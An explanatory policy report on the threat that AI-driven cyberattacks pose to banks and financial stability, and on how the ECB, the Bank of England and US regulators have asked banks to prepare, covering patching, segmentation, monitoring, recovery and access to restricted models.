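- **Criminals attack smaller firms.** Some crypto companies go bankrupt and one bank has to be wound up or restructured. Customers of small banks move their money to larger ones, but the financial system keeps working.
- **States spy on large banks and central banks.** The intruders stay hidden for a long time and pass commercial secrets to foreign competitors. Payments continue as normal.
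- **A state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems.** (Clearing works out who owes what after a trade, and settlement completes the transfer.) The state also spreads false information and leaks its model to criminals, who join in. Backup arrangements fail, and the disruption becomes systemic.

Only the third scenario is a crisis of the whole financial system, and a lot has to go wrong for it to happen. The attacker has to want disruption more than money or secrets, the defenders have to lack a comparable model, and the backups have to fail under a synchronised attack.

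The ESRB is also concerned about Europe's access to the strongest models. Its July note described Project Glasswing as effectively halted by the June export-control directive, though the United States had already lifted the directive. The directive still supports the ESRB's point that European banks can't count on early access.

In October the IMF named cyberattacks as one of three main threats to financial stability, alongside a fall in AI-related share prices and a rise in government bond yields. The IMF's report called these risks "plausible near-term catalysts" for market turmoil, according to NDTV's *IMF Flags AI Risks, Cyber Threats To Global Financial Stability*. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said the cyber risks were "known and very much unknown".

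These threats could reinforce one another. *Cybersecurity and geopolitical risks in financial markets*, an OECD policy paper, finds that a cyber incident causes a bigger shock when markets are already under stress. Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets* reports that, in the IMF's stress test, banks holding more than a fifth of global banking assets would have less capital than regulators require. An attack on payments would be more dangerous if those banks were already short of capital.

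The IMF also said that in more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it. That share was more than double the 2021 figure, according to Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026). VulnCheck's figure for 2025 was much lower, at 29%, but the two figures probably come from different data. Both appear to cover only flaws that attackers exploited.

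The danger is greater in some countries. Axadle's *IMF warns of elevated AI market correction risk and cyber threats* reports that Caio Ferreira, an IMF official, said many emerging markets had spent too little on preventing attacks. Adrian and colleagues say that banks there often buy custom software from small suppliers, which may take longer to issue patches.

### What past outages show

The incidents these bodies cite show how a technical failure can spread, but most were not attacks. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system and a February 2025 outage of TARGET, the payment and settlement services run by the euro area's central banks. They say both showed that operational problems can spill over into core markets.

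The ESRB's example is the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a faulty update to the firm's security software disabled computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. The incident shows that a fault in one shared program can disrupt many firms at once, even when it comes from an update meant to protect them.

Direct losses from cyberattacks have mostly been modest. The IMF's 2024 blog post *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* gives the credit agency Equifax as an exception. Equifax paid more than $1 billion in penalties after a 2017 breach that affected about 150 million people. The breach was very expensive for Equifax, but it did not stop payments across the financial system.

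### Reasons for doubt

No one has reported an AI-driven attack that caused a financial crisis. The attacks on South Korean banks exposed customers' data but did not set off a wider crisis. The IMF's *Global financial stability report, April 2024* (2024) found that cyber incidents of any kind had "thus far not been systemic". The CrowdStrike failure three months later, which the ESRB calls the largest operational incident in history, did not start a financial crisis either.

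An accidental outage is only a partial guide to what an attack could do, because the cause of an outage usually doesn't change while engineers work on it. An attacker can choose the worst moment, damage the backups and strike again during the recovery. But attackers who want money have a reason to keep the banking system working, since they need it to move what they steal. A hostile state may not have that reason, though an attack that spread across borders could also hurt its own banks.

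The warnings also go further than the tests behind them. The ESRB states that models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, relying on tests in the UK AISI's simulated company network. Neither that network nor the hardened one that later models took over had human defenders, whereas large banks employ people to watch for intruders.

Old and unusual bank software could help either attackers or defenders. Adrian and colleagues list as a mitigating factor that AI performs worse against custom-built systems. But they also warn in the same note that models can exploit old code in languages that few human attackers understand. They give no test on real banking software that would show which effect is larger.

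Officials disagreed from the start about whether the financial system was ready for AI-driven attacks. In April 2026, UK firms and authorities called the country's financial sector "prepared". The same month, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said the financial system was not ready, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats*. In May, the IMF added that defences would "inevitably be breached".

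The British statement and Georgieva could both be right, because the statement was partly the sector's assessment of itself and she was speaking about a much larger system. Banks that can recover from a failure of their own may still struggle if their suppliers and the banks that owe them money fail on the same day. G7 finance ministers have agreed to simulate AI-driven attacks, according to Tin Tức's *IMF cảnh báo rủi ro từ AI và tấn công mạng* (2026). These exercises could show how banks would cope with such a day if they include several failures at once.

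## What financial supervisors have asked of banks

A financial supervisor is a public authority that inspects banks and can order them to correct weaknesses. Supervisors in the euro area and Britain both want banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks with faster patching, closer monitoring, better checks on suppliers and practice at recovering from a breach. The European Central Bank (ECB) has been firmer, setting a deadline for written plans, while the Bank of England prefers to work the problem out with banks. American officials have taken the lightest approach.

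### The ECB's letter of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks. The ECB directly supervises about 110 of these banks, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). In her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan to its supervisory team. The plan had to set out what the bank would do, who would be responsible, what resources they would have and when they would finish.

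The letter treats AI-driven attacks as a lasting change and doesn't tie the danger to any one model. It says that the new models don't create entirely new risks, but make existing ones arrive faster and on a larger scale. The most urgent work falls into four areas:

- **Exposed systems.** Banks should identify the software they run, including open-source components and products from suppliers, and reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach through the internet. They should repair the most exposed systems first.
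- **Patching.** They should prepare for more patches, arriving more often, with enough staff to install them and a quick way to approve emergency changes.
- **Monitoring.** They should watch access records and network traffic more closely for signs of an intruder.
- **Management and suppliers.** Boards should check that budgets and staffing are sufficient, and that suppliers can also patch quickly. A bank stays fully accountable for services it has outsourced.

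The other tasks depend on the first. When a flaw like Copy Fail becomes public, a bank without an accurate list of its software has to search for affected machines before it can start patching them.

The letter also asks for slower, structural work. Banks should replace old technology or, where they can't, protect it with extra controls. They should divide their networks into separate parts and keep checking users and devices that are already inside. The letter advises them to assume that an attacker will get past their outer defences, possibly with a zero-day. It suggests crisis exercises in which attacks come quickly and in large numbers, destroy data or disable a cloud provider.

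Beyond computer security, the letter suggests that banks consider whether their lending policies reflect the new risks. It doesn't explain why, but presumably a company may be unable to repay its loans after a serious hack.

### How binding the letter is

Buch's letter relies on an existing EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and adds no new law. DORA covers firms' ability to keep vital services running through a disruption, or to restore them. The law firm Linklaters (2026) explains that DORA already requires financial firms to have a board-approved framework for managing technology risk, to detect threats and to respond to incidents. DORA also specifies terms that firms must include in contracts with technology suppliers.

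In practice, banks have little choice about sending a plan, but they can largely decide what goes into it. The detailed actions in the letter's annex are "for consideration", and the letter mentions no penalty. InfoCom reports that the ECB has not planned any penalties, though it can use the plans to compare banks and intervene where it finds gaps.

A plan also gives supervisors something to enforce. If a bank writes that it will replace an old payment system by June and doesn't, its supervisors can ask why in July. The letter's firmest demand is that banks deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already found, for example during inspections or in a 2024 test of how banks would recover from a cyberattack. The ECB can take enforcement measures if a bank leaves serious faults uncorrected, according to Becker (2026), in *EZB*.

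In return, the ECB postponed the 2026 edition of a questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and promised to consider other changes case by case. AFME, a trade association for banks in Europe's wholesale financial markets, had asked it to cancel that edition and to delay inspections and certain penetration tests, arguing that these exercises take up the specialists whom banks need for repairs.

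Granting such requests carries a risk, because a penetration test takes up specialists' time but may reveal a weakness that the bank's plan doesn't list. A questionnaire is easier to give up, because it mostly collects what the bank already knows about itself.

The deadline doesn't apply to smaller banks, which national authorities supervise. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) expects those authorities, including Germany's BaFin, to make similar demands. Until they do, supervisors are putting the most pressure on the banks that can best afford security staff. The mildest of the three scenarios the ESRB published with the letter starts with attacks on smaller firms. Linklaters notes the ESRB's concern that the weakest institution could affect the whole system.

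### What followed the deadline

The ECB was assessing the plans on 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for euro area finance ministers. On 1 December, nearly five months after the letter, Buch told the European Parliament that the ECB would review the plans and then share good practice with banks, as Canepa and Lauer (2026) reported in *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*.

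Buch also said that attacks on euro area banks had increased markedly over the past year and had become faster and more intense, but that the work needed to improve security had not really changed. Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) reports that Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, put the number of euro area attacks that were political or aimed at critical infrastructure at almost 200 in 2025, six times as many as in 2022. That rise came before Mythos Preview, and the figures include many targets other than banks, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the newest models.

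The ECB's annual review of banks, published on 19 November, found weaknesses in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Some of these weaknesses may be minor, and the percentage doesn't show how many would let an attacker stop payments. But a bank with known faults needs time and staff to fix them more than it needs a new model to find others.

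The ECB imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks in 2026. Becker reports that only 12% of the measures concerned operational risk, which normally includes technology failures, while 33% concerned credit risk. The number of new measures fell by about half, as the ECB concentrated on the most serious weaknesses. A bank can therefore have a recognised weakness without getting a new order to repair it. The figures don't prove that the ECB neglected cybersecurity, because many banks may already have been under orders to correct older faults.

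newmoney's *Τα 6 μέτωπα που ανοίγει ο SSM* (2026) reports that one of the ECB's two main priorities for 2027 to 2029 is resilience to technological risk, which covers cybersecurity, dependence on cloud providers and the safe use of AI.

### Britain's preference for cooperation

The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on 15 May, almost two months before the ECB's letter. They told firms to be able to prevent, detect, contain and respond to attacks effectively. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* quotes their judgement that frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and were working faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

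The claim about skill was stronger than the public evidence in May, because AISI had used only simulated networks that nobody was defending to test whether the models could carry out a whole intrusion.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but told reporters on the day of the ECB's letter, "It's not about issuing edicts," according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. He wanted supervisors and banks to work out together how to share what they know about vulnerabilities. The Bank had long given British banks firm advice on their defences but had not set them a public deadline.

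Cooperation helps when banks share software that has a flaw. A bank that finds the flaw can warn the others, but it may hesitate if it expects its supervisor to hold the flaw against it. The disadvantage is that an invitation to cooperate has the least effect on the banks that most need to change. A bank that has put off replacing old systems for ten years can attend every meeting and still not replace them.

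British and euro area supervisors differ less than the word "edicts" suggests. Buch's references include the British joint statement, advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and guidance published in June by CMORG, a joint body of British financial firms and authorities. The ECB also plans to share its conclusions and may hold workshops. Its overview describes its role as raising awareness, setting expectations and sharing information, which is close to what Bailey proposed. The main practical difference is that each large euro area bank had to put its intentions in writing by a fixed date.

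In November 2026 British regulators began consulting on cyber guidance that would add no new rules. Such guidance helps firms meet duties they already have. In a dispute, a firm that ignored published guidance will find it harder to argue that its precautions were reasonable.

Britain is also working on what bankers call "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank that has been attacked could restart on a spare system independent of its main one. This could shorten disruptions in which one bank cannot send payments and others run short of cash as a result. If the bank could resume payments from the spare system within an hour, most of the others could still settle their debts that day.

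The spare system has to be independent of the main one in its software as well as its location, because if both run the same flawed software, an attacker can use the same flaw to break into both. Deciding how often the spare should copy the bank's records is harder. Copying them every minute keeps it almost up to date, but also copies any balance that an attacker has altered. Copying them once a night improves the chance of keeping a clean version, but the bank could lose up to a day's transactions, which staff would have to reconstruct from other banks' records. Keeping several copies of different ages helps, provided an intruder can't reach all of them.

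### The lighter American approach

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of banks in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The meeting did not oblige the banks to do anything, but bank chiefs have good reason to listen to the head of an authority that supervises them. These chiefs set security budgets, and the meeting reached them three months before the ECB's letter did.

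In public, the Federal Reserve has talked more about helping banks use AI. On the day of the ECB's letter, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses. CNA contrasts this with the ECB's position and notes that she focused on innovation rather than threats to the financial system. But Bowman was speaking about banks' own use of AI, while Buch was writing about people who use it to attack banks, so a supervisor could relax its rules for a bank's customer-service chatbot and still be strict about patching.

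Three US regulators questioned banks in October. The answers help officials learn how prepared banks are, but a bank can answer without changing its defences.

Australian regulators have also warned firms, Pinsent Masons reports, that attackers can now find and exploit in minutes vulnerabilities that might once have taken experts months to find. The FCA said in its own alert that frontier AI was exposing weaknesses firms already had, and Buch takes the same view. If they are right, banks could have done much of this work before Mythos existed. That strengthens the case for a fixed deadline, because years of advice had not been enough.

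### Banks' access to restricted models

When the ECB asked for plans, euro area banks could not test Mythos, though some American banks could, including JPMorganChase, one of Project Glasswing's first partners. Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Mythos still excluded euro area banks on 7 July. The US government had lifted its export controls on the newer Mythos 5 a week earlier, so those controls alone no longer explained the exclusion.

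ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) observed that the ECB could demand repair plans, milestones and penetration tests from banks but couldn't give them the tool that Anthropic reserved for others. The ESRB warned that the EU is exposed to "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks" because leading AI providers are concentrated outside it.

How much banks lost by not having access to Mythos depends on the software. They benefited when Microsoft or another Glasswing partner fixed a product they also use. But an American partner had no reason to examine the programs a bank in Madrid had written for itself, or how it had connected them. A bank with access could search its own programs with Mythos, whereas the Spanish bank had to use a weaker model or its own staff.

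The advantage may be modest in practice, because the ECB's review suggests that most banks already know of flaws they have not yet fixed. Mythos would help such a bank more by showing which known flaws an attacker could combine to reach the payment system than by finding more of them. Its skill at writing exploits would be useful for this.

Unequal access could also do harm by making people trust some banks less. According to CNA, the ESRB warned that disruption could start runs on companies or countries that people consider less secure. Depositors who know that some American banks have the best defensive tool and European banks don't might decide that European banks are less safe during an attack, even if the tool makes little difference.

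Anthropic has since widened access through its code scanner and its verification programme for security teams. The European Banking Authority says EU banks are already using frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, Cyprus Mail reports. The article doesn't name the models, and some may be public ones that refuse much of the work a security team needs.

The European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency planned to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026, which Linklaters describes as guidance on how AI providers can give EU organisations access to advanced models for security work. Clear procedures would help a provider that was willing to give access but unsure whom to trust. They wouldn't require providers to give access, and they couldn't stop the US government from suspending it again.

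A bank that gets access to such a model also comes to depend on it. According to the ECB's overview, more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI. If a bank reorganises its patching around one American model, it needs a way to continue when that model becomes unavailable, as two did overnight because of the June 2026 directive.

### Whether the measures fit faster attacks

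Every supervisor puts faster patching near the top of its list of requests to banks, but faster patching helps less as attackers speed up. Suppose an exploit appears at a random time after a patch comes out, with an average wait of *m* days. If a bank takes *t* days to install the patch, the chance that attackers have an exploit before then is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). The table uses invented waiting times.

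| Time the bank takes to patch | Exploit appears after 10 days on average | Exploit appears after 1 day on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5 days | 39% | 99% |
| 1 day | 10% | 63% |
| 2 hours | Under 1% | 8% |

A bank that cuts its patching time from 30 days to five removes more than half of the danger from slower attackers, but almost none of the danger from faster ones. To be reasonably safe from the faster ones, the bank has to patch within hours, as the National Cyber Security Centre now advises. Few banks could patch every system that quickly, but banks could do it for a short list of exposed systems, so the ECB's instruction to protect those first is more realistic than a general demand for speed.

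In his letter for the Financial Stability Board, Bailey warned of "operational and resilience challenges" if firms' testing and recovery don't keep up with faster patching, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A supervisor that judged banks only by patching speed would reward them for skipping tests.

Because no patch exists for a zero-day, a bank needs the measures designed on the assumption that an intruder will get in.

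Dividing the network is the most useful of these because it works without anyone having to react. If an intruder can move freely among 1,000 machines, one break-in puts all of them at risk. Dividing them into 20 groups of 50 limits the intruder to 5% of the machines until they break through another barrier. Adrian and colleagues call the damage a breach can cause its "blast radius" and regard its growth as the main concern for financial stability. Old systems can be hard to divide, though, because their designers often assumed that every machine could connect to every other.

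Monitoring depends much more on speed. CrowdStrike found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move to other machines, so a team that needs an hour to examine an alert would often respond after they had moved. Adrian and colleagues warn that attack and defence at machine speed can outpace people altogether.

The ECB recommends defensive AI tools but wants human oversight of them, which can slow the tools down if a person has to approve every step. A bank could instead let software disconnect a suspicious machine from the network at once and have staff review the decision afterwards. This protects better against intruders, but the software will sometimes disconnect machines by mistake. If each of a bank's 10,000 machines were wrongly disconnected once every ten years, the bank would lose about three machines a day. Losing a laptop is a nuisance, but losing the server that sends payments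 is a serious problem. The ECB's letter leaves banks to decide which machines software may disconnect without approval, and they need to do so in advance.

Recovery matters most if everything else fails. It doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the attacker used, so it remains useful however capable models become. It limits how long payments stop, but it can't bring back stolen data, and it fails if the attacker has damaged the backups. Politis' *ΕΚΤ* reports that Buch told the European Parliament that resilience doesn't make a bank immune to shocks, and that banks must be able to keep providing services in difficult times.

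The supervisors' lists therefore contain the right measures, but a plan is weak evidence that a bank has carried them out. A bank can meet the ECB's deadline by promising to divide its network by 2028, without having changed the network at all. Supervisors would learn more from exercises, such as having a bank disconnect its main payment system on a quiet Sunday and measuring how many hours it takes to send a correct payment from the backup.

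The supervisors' timetable is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. In the 116 days banks had to write their plans, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Buch was therefore sensible not to tie the plans to one model. Even so, if a bank based its patching targets on what Mythos could do in July, those targets may have been too low by October.

### What supervisors cannot control

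These authorities can require a bank to prepare for an attack, but they don't decide whether a developer releases a model. Developers, and sometimes governments, determine how capable the attacker's tools are and when they become available. Adrian and colleagues conclude that banks and their supervisors can't deal with the threat alone, and call for governments and companies across the economy to work together. One reason they give is that a bank deciding how much to spend on security doesn't count the losses its failure would cause others.

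DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee technology suppliers that they have designated as critical to the financial sector, and Linklaters reports that the authorities are discussing the new threats with these suppliers. This oversight could help with a cloud company on which hundreds of banks depend, but it doesn't cover an AI developer that sells banks nothing important, even if criminals use its model against them.

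Even two weeks' warning of a much more capable model would let a supervisor tell banks to postpone routine changes to their systems, bring in extra staff and finish their most urgent patches. Developers already give some governments early access to their models for testing, so those governments know about some models before release. An open-weight model from a developer that tells no one in advance would still take banks by surprise.
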